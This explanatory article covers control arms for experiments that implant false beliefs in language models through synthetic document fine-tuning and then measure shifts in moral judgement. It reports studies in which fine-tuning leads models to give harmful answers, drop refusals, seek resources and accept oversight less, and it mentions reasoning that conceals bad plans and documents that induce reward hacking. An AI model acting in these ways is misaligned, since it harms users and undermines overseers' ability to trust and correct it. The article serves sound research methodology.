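# Irrelevant and mismatched belief implants as controls in experiments on language models' moral judgement

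## How a belief is implanted, and what a before-and-after comparison leaves open

A belief implant is a claim, usually a false one, that researchers train into a language model until the model answers as if the claim were true. To study moral judgement, some researchers ask a model a set of moral questions, train a claim B into it, and ask the questions again. If the answers differ, B may be the cause, but the comparison cannot establish this because the training also changed the model in other ways. To separate the effect of B from these other effects, experimenters can train further copies of the same model on something else and measure how much their answers change. These copies are called control arms. Two kinds of control arm are given a belief of their own, either an irrelevant implant, which has no bearing on morality, or a mismatched implant, which resembles B but gives no reason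 to expect the moral change under study.

*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) makes an inference of this form, although its intervention changes the model's internal activity directly and uses no documents. The experimenters amplified a "consciousness vector", a direction in that activity which they associate with representations of self-consciousness. The model's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, then became more human-like on religiosity, moral values, hope and well-being. Before attributing the change in moral answers to consciousness, one would want to know how much an equally strong push along an unrelated direction changes them.

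The problem also arises in ordinary model development. Anthropic trains its Claude models on synthetic documents that fit the company's written constitution for them, as one of three training steps meant to align them. A developer who does this has reason to ask whether the content of the documents changed the model's behaviour, or whether further training of any kind would have produced some of the change.

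### Synthetic document fine-tuning

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. It adjusts numerical weights that the model uses for every answer, and there is no separate place to store a new belief without affecting anything else. Training on data with no moral content can therefore change the model's moral answers.

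Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model further on many machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. The procedure in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) is roughly as follows.

1. The researchers supply a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim holds. For the claim that nobody has free will, it might describe a run of brain studies that settled the matter, name the laboratories and give the reasoning. From this they draw a short list of key facts.
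2. For each key fact, a language model lists document types in which the fact might naturally turn up, such as news reports, textbook chapters or academic papers.
3. The model expands each type into document ideas, for instance a magazine profile of the scientist who ran the decisive study.
4. It writes several full documents for each idea.
5. It criticises and revises each document, removing contradictions with the universe context and leftovers such as an unfilled "[Name here]".
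6. The researchers fine-tune the target model on the whole collection as if it were extra pretraining text.

The last step uses a pretraining-style loss, the quantity that training pushes down. For a document of T tokens x₁ … x_T it is

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

the average surprise of the model at each token given the tokens before it. In the usual fine-tuning of a chat assistant, only the assistant's reply counts towards the loss. With SDF the whole text of the document counts, and the model never practises answering a question about the claim. Whatever shows up later in its answers has carried over from reading. A typical run is large for a single claim: Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens, and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages.

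Wang and colleagues say a model believes a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim across a wide range of contexts, and they leave open whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* describes models as having a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that an experimenter could look up. Researchers therefore also measure belief depth, which covers whether the model uses the claim in related reasoning, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents real knowledge. Beliefs implanted by SDF often pass these tests but sometimes fail them. So if a model's moral answers don't change after training, the implanted belief may have no effect on them, or the model may never have acquired it.

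### Other causes of the same result

The belief that nobody has free will is a convenient example because people have long suspected that it affects views on punishment. *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries* links belief in free will to the intuition that a wrongdoer could have acted otherwise and so deserves blame, which fits a retributive view of punishment. Early experiments on human readers supported this link. In one study reviewed in *Does Watching a Play about the Teenage Brain Affect Attitudes*, participants recommended a sentence for a man who had beaten someone to death. Those who had read a short neurobiological text rejecting free will recommended a sentence half as long as the control group did. A later series of studies found no such effect on blame or punishment. *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, a meta-analysis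 of this research by Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, found that the texts reliably changed what people reported believing about free will, but that the evidence for downstream effects came mainly from underpowered studies. So even in people, successfully changing a belief is weak evidence that moral behaviour will change too.

Now suppose that researchers implant this belief in a model and give it a hundred punishment dilemmas, each with a choice between a long and a short sentence. The model chooses the long sentence in 60 of them before training and in 45 afterwards. (The figures are invented.) This drop could have at least six causes besides the most obvious one, which is that a model that denies free will considers offenders less deserving of punishment and so punishes them less.

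One possibility is generic drift, a change that fine-tuning would cause whatever the data contained. The model may have been close to undecided on many of the dilemmas. If most of these close cases leaned towards the long sentence, a small change to the weights in no particular direction would switch more verdicts away from the long sentence than towards it, and the count would fall. Close cases are probably common, since *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that some verdicts on everyday disputes flip when the only change to the story is an added detail that a conversation took place over breakfast.

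The genre of the documents might also affect the model's answers. A model trained on 20 million tokens of textbooks, briefings and news reports may adopt their detached tone and prefer the option that sounds more measured, which in a punishment dilemma is often the shorter prison sentence. Documents about bridge maintenance in the same genres would then have the same effect.

Subject matter is harder to dismiss, because there is direct evidence that it spreads. Slocum and colleagues implanted a false claim about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and give an example in which the model mentioned the drug to a user asking about a career in healthcare policy. Their precautions (the ordinary web pages, and a marker at the start of each synthetic document) reduced such mentions but did not eliminate them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025)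 reports a related effect in models' internal activations. A model trained on documents about free will may likewise bring up brains, genes and upbringing whenever it is asked about an offender, and these considerations favour leniency even if every document defended free will. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found that training on liberal or conservative conversations caused smaller shifts on topics further in meaning from the training subject, though it still influenced a separate task on gender bias. Punishment is closely related to free will, so a sizeable spillover would not be surprising.

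The documents can also teach the moral verdict directly, because the universe contexts of Slocum and colleagues include the claim's potential implications. If a context about free will mentions that courts have since shortened their sentences, the experiment no longer tests whether the model drew the verdict from the belief. Experimenters have to remove such passages from the context before they generate the documents.

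Exposure to falsehoods may itself affect a model, whatever the falsehoods are about. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers. The average harm score on provocative prompts rose from 0.07 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, a case of emergent misalignment (broadly harmful answers after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data). Answers to a moral questionnaire also shifted. These results may not carry over to SDF, because the trivia models were trained to give wrong answers to a user, whereas an SDF model is trained on false prose. When Wang and colleagues used SDF to implant false instructions for dangerous activities, the model's score on a standard safety test fell only from 0.96 to 0.90. The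 free will case differs further because the claim itself is disputed, and the plain falsehoods are the invented studies and laboratories around it.

Training can also shift a model's persona, meaning the character whose attitudes and manner its answers express, and this can take very little data. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models on about 140 items from personality questionnaires, each with the answer that a highly narcissistic, psychopathic or manipulative person would give. The data contained no explicit instructions to deceive, manipulate or endorse harm, but on dilemmas where a harmful act serves a greater good, endorsement of the act rose from 49.6% to 71.9%. In the free-will experiment, the documents might lead the model to adopt the persona of a humane neuroscientist or a prison reformer, and it would then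 give short sentences because such a person would. This is the closest of the six rival explanations to the hypothesis under test, since such a person may well deny free will too. The two explanations differ in whether the belief helps produce the verdict or merely accompanies the persona.

The last rival explanation is damage to the model's abilities. A model that has lost some of its reading skill may miss that the crime was planned, or default to whichever option is listed second. If the short sentence is listed second more often than not, the count of long sentences drops. Wang and colleagues tested for such damage and found little of it in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B but a large loss in GPT-4o-mini. They attribute the loss to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which trains only on assistant replies, so they had to present each document as a reply to a dummy message. Implanting the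 same belief with the same documents can therefore have very different side effects in different models.

### Four kinds of control

The target implant is the belief whose effect an experiment sets out to measure. An irrelevant implant is a false fact with no moral bearing, implanted by the same procedure and with the same amount of training. The claim that cakes bake best at 450°F, which both Wang and Slocum used, would work as the irrelevant implant in the free-will experiment. A copy of the model trained on this claim reads the same number and types of documents as the copy trained on the free-will belief, and it also learns a falsehood. If its count of long sentences also falls to 45, there is no remaining change for the belief about free will to explain. The irrelevant implant therefore controls for generic drift, document format, exposure to falsehoods and damage to abilities together,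 though a shift in this copy's results does not show which of them caused it. It does not control for subject matter, because documents about cake do not discuss courts or brains.

An implanted belief can be false and still be relevant to moral judgement. Of the five false facts in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, the ones about cake and Roman concrete would work as irrelevant controls. The claim that Kansas voters accepted an abortion ban, which they rejected, would not, because implanting it involves training a model on thousands of documents about a moral controversy. Psychologists have used the same kind of control with people. In another of the studies that *Does Watching a Play about the Teenage Brain Affect Attitudes* reviews, students recommended shorter prison sentences after a term of introductory neuroscience, while a term of geography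 did not change the sentences students recommended.

A mismatched implant is a belief that resembles the target in subject or kind but does not predict the moral change. The obvious candidate is the opposite belief, that everyone has full free will, because its training documents cover the same topics, such as brains, courts and choices. If the copy of the model that learns this belief also becomes lenient, the subject is the likelier cause. If it becomes harsher, the content of the belief matters, though it could be acting either as a belief or through a persona. Opposite document sets can have opposite effects. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents discussing Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in how its tasks are scored could raise or lower that behaviour. A milder mismatch keeps the subject but omits the disputed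 claim. *Manipulating free will beliefs using online video games* describes the standard version for human readers, in which the control group reads a passage about consciousness that never mentions free will.

A format-matched control tests the effect of document format by using training data with the same document types, length and style as the target data but different content. This content can be true. For example, training on accurate textbook chapters and news reports about rivers would show the effect of the genres alone, and the difference between that arm and the cake arm would roughly indicate how much exposure to falsehoods adds.

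A volume-matched control matches the target data in tokens, documents or training steps. It addresses generic drift and damage to abilities to the extent that these grow with the amount of training. The choice of unit affects the comparison. Wang and colleagues compared synthetic documents with real news articles, which were about twice as long on average, so they matched the two sets by tokens; matching by documents would have given the news arm about twice as much text. Slocum and colleagues generated extra samples when their comparison texts ran short, and in another test they varied the number of distinct documents while keeping the number of training steps fixed. Both teams were studying how well a belief is implanted, but researchers studying moral judgement have to make the same choice.

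One arm can satisfy several of these definitions. A carefully made irrelevant implant is also format-matched and volume-matched, and Slocum and colleagues estimate that writing the documents for one claim costs about $80. None of the four isolates a change of persona, so an experimenter also needs a separate measurement, such as a personality questionnaire given to every arm alongside the dilemmas. Lulla and colleagues took such measurements on "dark" models and on "light" models trained on the same items with the answers reversed. The two moved in opposite directions on a personality test that shared no items with the training data, which generic drift would not explain.

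### What counts as a moral judgement

The simplest measure is a verdict on a dilemma, in which the model says whether someone should do a harmful act or picks one of two outcomes. Verdicts are easy to count but hard to interpret, because a general habit of saying yes looks like a moral change. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compares moral scenarios with a non-moral baseline to account for generic response preferences. This baseline is a control on the test questions, so the training still needs its own control. The same study uses the CNI questionnaire, which splits a set of verdicts into sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a preference for inaction (I). After fine-tuning, a rise in I alone would suggest that the model has become more passive rather than changed its morals.

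The choice of dilemmas matters for the same reason. Lulla and colleagues used incongruent dilemmas, in which a harmful act breaks a moral rule but brings a better outcome, and congruent ones, in which both the rule and the outcome count against the act. Their dark models' endorsement of harm rose by about 22 percentage points on each kind (from 22.3% to 44.3% on the congruent dilemmas). If the study had used only incongruent dilemmas, the rise would have looked like a shift towards utilitarian thinking. The equal rise on congruent dilemmas is much more consistent with a general readiness to do harm. A habit of answering yes could in principle produce it too, though half the training answers agreed and half disagreed.

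Other researchers classify the reasons a model gives. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) gave language models more than 600 trolley problems and sorted their stated reasons into consequentialist ones, which appeal to outcomes, and deontological ones, which appeal to duties and rules. The advanced models tended to give deontological reasons when the two sides of the problem were balanced and consequentialist reasons when they were not. A comparison before and after training therefore needs to use the same scenarios both times. Reasons are especially informative in the free-will experiment, because a model that shortens a sentence and explains that the offender could not have done otherwise is at least citing the implanted belief.

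Questionnaires ask the model to rate general statements. For example, part of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale covers impartial concern for everyone's good, and the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 36 items on matters such as care, equality, loyalty and authority. Questionnaires produce clear scores, but they measure the views a model states, which may differ from its verdict in a particular case.

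Finally, a researcher can let the model answer freely and have a second model judge the answers. The scoring rules vary considerably. Vaugrante and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 320 provocative prompts and kept only the most harmful answer to each, so their harm score reflects the model's near-worst behaviour. A more common measure is the misalignment rate, the share of sampled answers that a judge model scores as misaligned, usually counting only coherent answers.

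Most of the available figures on the side effects of fine-tuning are misalignment rates, which count hostile, deceptive or dangerous answers. They are not designed to measure moral verdicts, such as whether a burglar should get two years or five. A model's verdicts could change on every punishment dilemma without a judge flagging a single answer, so a control arm with a misalignment rate near zero may have shifted its verdicts on punishment by 15 points in a hundred. Judged harm and professed morals can even move in opposite directions. In the experiments of Vaugrante and colleagues, training on insecure code raised the average harm score from 0.07 to 0.39. On the moral questionnaire, where negative values mean agreement with the original model's dominant moral outlook and positive values mean its reverse, the same training moved the average from −0.17 to −0.29, closer to the original outlook.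 Training on wrong trivia answers moved it the other way, to 0.09. The questionnaire result for code deserves limited weight, since the researchers found some items ambiguous and the code models often replied with irrelevant code.

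## How far answers move with resampling, rewording and harmless fine-tuning

A language model can change its moral verdict without any training. Chat models usually pick each token at random according to the probabilities they assign, so the same weights can give different answers to the same question. Small changes in wording alter those probabilities, and harmless fine-tuning also shifts answers. To attribute a shift to an implanted belief, an experimenter has to show that it exceeds the variation from all three sources.

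### Repeated questions and reworded stories

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* measures how much models' verdicts vary without added fine-tuning. It uses 2,939 disputes posted to the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" in early 2025. Four models decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or gave no verdict. The researchers ran each unaltered story three times, then changed either the story or the way they asked about it, and counted how many verdicts flipped.

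| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (three runs not unanimous) | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% |
| Trivial edit to the story | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% |
| Persuasive remark added | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% |
| Story retold from another point of view | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% |
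| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% |
| No instructions or answer options | 47% | 53% | 51% | 69% |

The researchers conclude that trivial edits change answers little more than resampling does. The comparison slightly understates the effect of the edits, because resampling was measured over three runs, which have more chances to disagree than the single run of each edited story. Retelling the story or changing the instructions changes answers much more than resampling does.

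A total also moves less than the flip rate suggests, because flips in opposite directions cancel. Suppose that 8 of every 100 verdicts in the invented punishment experiment flip on resampling, independently and with equal chances of going either way. The count of long sentences would typically move by about √8, or roughly 3. Resampling alone could easily lower the count from 60 to 56, but would hardly ever lower it to 45.

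Trivial edits flipped verdicts about equally in both directions, but other changes did not. When the researchers removed the instructions and showed the models only the story, the share of verdicts blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. This 29-point drop is larger than the 22-point rise in endorsement of harm that Lulla and colleagues produced through training, although the tasks differ. Editing the prompt between the "before" and "after" measurements could therefore shift moral verdicts even if the implant had no effect. Verdicts that blamed no one or everyone were much less stable than verdicts that blamed the other party, so the choice of dilemmas also affects how much noise to expect.

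Text with no bearing on a dilemma can shift a model's answer. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) assembled 60 distractors. Half were short stories and half were images, with equal numbers of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. A pleasant story might describe a picnic and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They excluded stories that had a moral lesson or described an event, such as a death in the family, that might excuse someone from ordinary duties. They placed the distractors before questions from three collections of moral scenarios and read the probability of each answer directly from the model, which removes sampling noise.

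On dilemmas where both options break a moral rule, such as whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide, the stories changed the probability of a given choice by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. They also changed answers to some clear cases. When an unpleasant story came first, Llama 3.2 3B's average probability of choosing the moral option fell by 30 points.

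Most of Llama's 30-point fall came from having extra text in front of the question. The gap between unpleasant and neutral stories was at most 9 points for any model, so Llama must have lost at least 20 points with neutral stories as well. When Gemma 3 4B judged other people's everyday behaviour, however, the unpleasantness was responsible. Unpleasant stories raised its probability of answering "It's wrong" by 48 points compared with no story and 53 compared with a neutral one. Without the neutral stories, the two results would look alike. These stories serve as a control for prompts, as an irrelevant implant does for training.

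Shaw and colleagues found that distractors affected GPT-4.1 less than the other models, which had three or four billion parameters in the text experiments. However, larger models were not reliably more resistant, and telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not consistently help. Distractors still shifted verdicts on longer Reddit disputes, but the direction varied by model.

### Checking the measurement against itself

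Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, also examines the effect of training, and is unusually careful about how small a change the measurement can detect. The experiments test what a model would do rather than how it judges other people. One set of questions tests self-interest by checking whether the model declines offers of resources, access or influence beyond what its task needs. Another tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified by its operator. A third consists of 35 clearly harmful requests that the model should refuse.

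The first two sets each have 30 questions, called stems. A separate model rewrote each stem in six ways, giving 180 prompts per set. Paraphrasing reduces the influence of any one wording, but the prompts are not independent, because a model that mishandles one version of a stem will probably mishandle the others. Kaplan therefore treats the stem as the unit of evidence. In these data, the correlation between paraphrases made the variance of a comparison up to three times as large as it would be if every reply were independent.

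A language model classifies each reply as aligned or not, with hedged replies counting as not aligned. Comparisons between two versions of a model are paired, prompt by prompt. If aⱼ and bⱼ are the shares of aligned replies that the two versions give to the paraphrases of stem j, the drift over J stems is

D = (1/J) Σⱼ (aⱼ − bⱼ).

Pairing removes variation that arises because some stems are harder than others for both versions. To get a confidence interval, Kaplan draws 10,000 new sets of stems at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates D for each.

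The null test applies this procedure to two samples from the same unchanged model, so the true difference is zero. Across 40 versions of the models, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest. The 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 cases, as expected by chance. The classifier contributed little to this noise, since it gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored replies again. Most of the variability came from the models' own randomness, so adding questions would improve precision more than improving the classifier.

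Kaplan also reports the smallest drift that each comparison would detect 80% of the time. This equals 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the usual 5% significance threshold and 0.84 for the 80% chance of passing it. The smallest detectable drift was about 3 points for the steadiest model on self-interest and 6.5 to 11 points for the noisier ones. For harmful requests, which had no paraphrases, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these figures would take four times as many stems.

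When a comparison shows no clear effect, the 90% confidence interval still gives a bound on the size of the effect it could have missed. The bound is set by the end of the interval farther from zero, so an interval from −8.6 to +4.2 points gives a bound of ±8.6 points. Saying only that training "had no effect" would hide this, and a researcher who expects a belief to move verdicts by 5 points would learn very little from such a result.

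### Training on correct advice alone

To produce drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 6,000 medical questions with answers. In the 0% arm, every answer was correct. In the other arms, subtly harmful answers to the same questions replaced a fixed share of the correct ones, from 1% to 100% for Qwen and from 75% to 100% for Llama. The number of examples and the training settings stayed the same throughout, so the 0% arm is a control that matches the harmful arms in both format and volume. Other studies of good and bad advice use the same design.

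The comparison between the 0% arm and the untouched model comes closest here to measuring generic drift directly. The changes below are in percentage points, and negative numbers mean less aligned.

| Untouched model to correct-advice model | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines self-interested options | +1.1 | +5.0 | −2.2 |
| Refuses harmful requests | −9 | −31 | −19 |

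The drift on self-interest was small and may be zero. The 5-point gain for Qwen without reasoning had an interval that narrowly excluded zero. When Kaplan set aside replies that took no position, the gain fell to 2.5 points and the interval included zero. Llama's change has the ±8.6 bound just mentioned. In Qwen with reasoning on, acceptance of oversight fell from 91.4% to 88.5%. Fine-tuning on prudent financial advice produced a similar result, with a change in Qwen's self-interest score of −0.3 and a bound of ±4.5.

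Refusals moved much further. The 9-point drop is within the noise, and all three refusal comparisons were exploratory, but drops of 19 and 31 points after training on sound medical advice are hard to ignore. The size of generic drift therefore depends on what the experimenter measures, even for one model and one dataset.

The choice of reference can make the effect of harmful data look larger or smaller. With reasoning on, the fully harmful arm of Qwen refused 62.3% of harmful requests, 25 points fewer than the untouched model's 87.1%. The correct-advice arm refused 78.6%, so about a third of that fall occurred without any harmful advice. On self-interest with reasoning off, the fully harmful arm was 38 points below the untouched model but 43 below the correct-advice arm, so comparing it with the untouched model would slightly understate the effect of the harmful data.

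Some generic effects of fine-tuning do not show up in the answers' alignment. The original Qwen almost never ran out of tokens before answering, but the version fine-tuned on correct advice did so at least once on 30% of prompts. Kaplan also measured movement along an internal direction associated with power-seeking. Correct advice moved Qwen along this direction even though the model did not behave more self-interestedly, and harmful content added only about half as much further movement. Experiments that measure internal shifts after a belief implant therefore need a control arm too.

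Correct medical advice may teach a model to sound like a careful professional, and a model with that persona might decline extra power for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning in general. The 0% arm also had only one training run on each model, so these figures provide little evidence of how much a second run would differ.

### Changes that a test can miss

Before the main experiments, Kaplan ran a broader set of 47 stems covering seven dimensions of alignment. The fully harmful fine-tune lowered the overall score by only 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, so a study that reported only this score would have found no clear effect. But self-interest worsened by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16, though the second result was borderline. If the seven dimensions had equal weight, an 18-point fall in one would lower the average by less than 3 points, and small rises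 in others could offset part of that. A moral questionnaire that averages over care, loyalty and authority can hide a change in one of them in the same way.

In a dimension-by-dimension comparison, the largest of several noisy changes tends to be an overestimate. Kaplan wrote new stems for the two dimensions that had moved most and measured them again. The self-interest effect shrank from about 18 points to 12 but remained clear.

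The 12-point figure comes from Qwen with reasoning on, where the model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. The results across the full series of doses show how much this setting matters. They are given as drift on self-interest, in points, relative to the correct-advice arm.

| Share of harmful answers in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
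| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama (no reasoning phase) | not trained | not trained | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, a model whose training data was three-quarters harmful was indistinguishable from one trained on correct advice. The same model was 30 points less aligned with reasoning off. Internal readings were consistent with the second result and rose steadily with the share of harmful training data.

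Kaplan checked the reasoning behind the answers and found that the model planned something bad and then wrote an acceptable answer in under 2% of replies, though the check was coarse. In a separate experiment on the 75% model, just 256 tokens of reasoning cut the drift from 21 points to 5, even though the model usually reached the limit before it had finished. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, also seemed to remove some of the drift, but this result is less certain.

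Kaplan offers three explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so fine-tuning may have changed mainly how the model behaves when it answers directly. Reasoning may also restore the effect of the original safety training. And because reasoning moves every version of Qwen towards a perfect score, it leaves less room for differences, although a ceiling effect could not hide a 30-point gap. The first explanation matters most for belief implants, because documents written like news reports and textbooks also contain no chains of thought before an answer. If it is right, an implant could change the verdicts on punishment that a model gives immediately but not those it gives after reasoning, and an experimenter who tested only one setting would draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

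### Harmless data and the loss of refusals

The drop in refusals after correct advice is consistent with earlier results. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that training on ordinary, widely used datasets could weaken a model's safety behaviour even when nobody intended it, though less than harmful data did. It is not obvious why training a model to summarise dialogues or solve arithmetic problems should affect how it responds to a request for help with a crime.

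Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, propose a mathematical answer. Let θ* be the weights of the safe model and Δθ a small change to them. The resulting loss of safe behaviour is approximately

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sharply the model's safe answers change as the weights move in each direction. In practice a few directions dominate F. If fine-tuning were a random push in a space of n dimensions, only about d/n of its squared length would fall in d sensitive directions, and with billions of weights the damage would be negligible.

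Fine-tuning is not a random push, however. It follows the gradient g of the training loss, and after a short time t the weights have moved by roughly

−t g + (t²/2)(∇g)g.

The first term may avoid the sensitive directions entirely, but the second, which describes how the path bends as training proceeds, can point into them. Movement in those directions then grows as t². The loss of safety depends on the square of that movement, so it grows at least as fast as t⁴ early in training. At that rate, doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16. Springer and colleagues prove this under the assumption that the path does bend into the sensitive directions. Their experiments confirm that a few directions dominate, but they do not test the fourth-power law.

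Those experiments do show how much the damage varies. A judge model scored answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. "LoRA" (low-rank adaptation) trains a small set of added weights, and "full" training adjusts all of the model's weights.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3 1.7B, full | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
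| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 random maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 selected instructions | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but their figures include two exceptions. Llama's harmfulness score was 1.10 after LoRA training on either summaries or maths problems, compared with 1.11 before. Training on the same maths problems raised Qwen's score from 1.24 to 3.63. A control arm run on one model therefore cannot replace one run on another.

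The two rows of instructions show a problem for anyone designing a control. Both sets contain 100 examples from Alpaca, but the researchers chose one set at random and the other because its training gradients resembled those of harmful examples. After full fine-tuning, Llama scored 1.76 with the random set and 3.70 with the selected set. Datasets matched in format and volume can therefore cause different amounts of drift, and the drift from one harmless dataset may not predict the drift from another. If the fourth-power argument holds in practice, even a slight difference in the amount of training is also risky.

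Later measurements also show that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety, though it does not always do so. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B after ordinary LoRA training on maths problems, again smaller than the losses after harmful training. The Llama model discussed above may have been unaffected because it was a different model or because that experiment used a small number of problems. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) disputes an earlier explanation that attributed the collapse in safety to a few unusual examples whose gradients conflict with safety. It argues that such examples are sufficient to cause a collapse but not necessary. On its account, harmless training leaves the model's internal representation of safety intact but disrupts a later stage, which determines whether that representation leads to a refusal.

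If this is correct, a model that has stopped refusing may still recognise that a request is harmful. It is also unclear how much harm the lost refusals involve. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) scored models trained on Alpaca both for complying with dangerous requests and for giving harmful answers. Compliance scores were generally higher, because models often gave a safe answer instead of refusing. Kaplan's data contain a similar mismatch. Llama's correct-advice arm refused harmful requests 19 points less often than the untouched model, yet a second judge, which graded one sample of the same replies from 1 to 7, scored them 0.46 higher on average.

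These results are therefore weak evidence about moral judgement, since a model can help someone pick a lock without judging burglary any differently. But they are still a warning that training on innocuous text can greatly change behaviour that the text never mentions.

### Stances and moral verdicts after ordinary training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how models' opinions changed during fine-tuning. They took four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models that had only been pretrained and trained them on one of two common datasets: WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions. At intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer was supportive, opposed or neutral.

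On immigration, fine-tuning on WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama 3 3B's answers by 38 points, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca changed the neutral share by only 1 point but raised support by 15 points. The models' scores on standard ability tests did not fall, so a check for damaged abilities would not have detected these changes in opinion.

The 38-point shift is not a good measure of generic drift. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat made the models neutral because its replies came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. The models were learning a stance from the data, though nobody had assembled it for that purpose. They also started without the habits of a finished chat model, which probably left more room for change. Further training on UltraFeedback, a common dataset of preferred and rejected answers, usually had a smaller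 effect, raising support on three topics by 1 to 27 points depending on the topic and training method. An experimenter could mistake a set of everyday conversations for a neutral control when it in fact carries opinions.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the internal representations of models before and after this kind of post-training. Directions corresponding to five kinds of moral concern were already present after pretraining, and later training modified them. This makes it plausible that fairly modest fine-tuning could alter how a model weighs concerns it already represents, but a change in representation does not necessarily change the model's verdicts.

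Lulla and colleagues tested four variants of their "dark" models on moral dilemmas, and the results differed between variants. On dilemmas where harm has no justification, endorsement of the harmful act reached 54.0% after Machiavellian training and 40.3% after narcissistic training, against 22.3% in the original models. These differences suggest that the content of the questionnaires mattered. But every trained condition taught the model something about its character, so the comparison cannot show how much of the increase would have followed fine-tuning on unrelated material. Adding a condition trained on the same number of questionnaire items about, say, food or travel would have directly measured how far harmless fine-tuning moves a chat model's moral verdicts.

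## Insecure code compared with secure code and code for teaching

The best-known controls for the side effects of fine-tuning come from experiments on computer code. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 exchanges in which a user asked for help with a programming task and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect Betley and colleagues named emergent misalignment. In a follow-up, *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mention praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice as examples.

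Many later studies reuse eight questions from that work. They ask, for example, what the model would do as ruler of the world, what it would wish for, what it thinks of women and men, and how to make a quick buck. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to them about 20% of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the original researchers picked these eight because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is probably the better guide to how the model answers in general.

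### What the first result left open

Comparing GPT-4o before and after this training does not show what in the training caused the change. Further training of any kind might have done so, since *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that new data can overwrite safety behaviour a model learned earlier. The cause might also have been training on thousands of replies that contained only code. The flaws in the code might have been enough, for instance if models associate such code with hacking. Or the model might have learned from the example of an assistant harming a user who trusted it.

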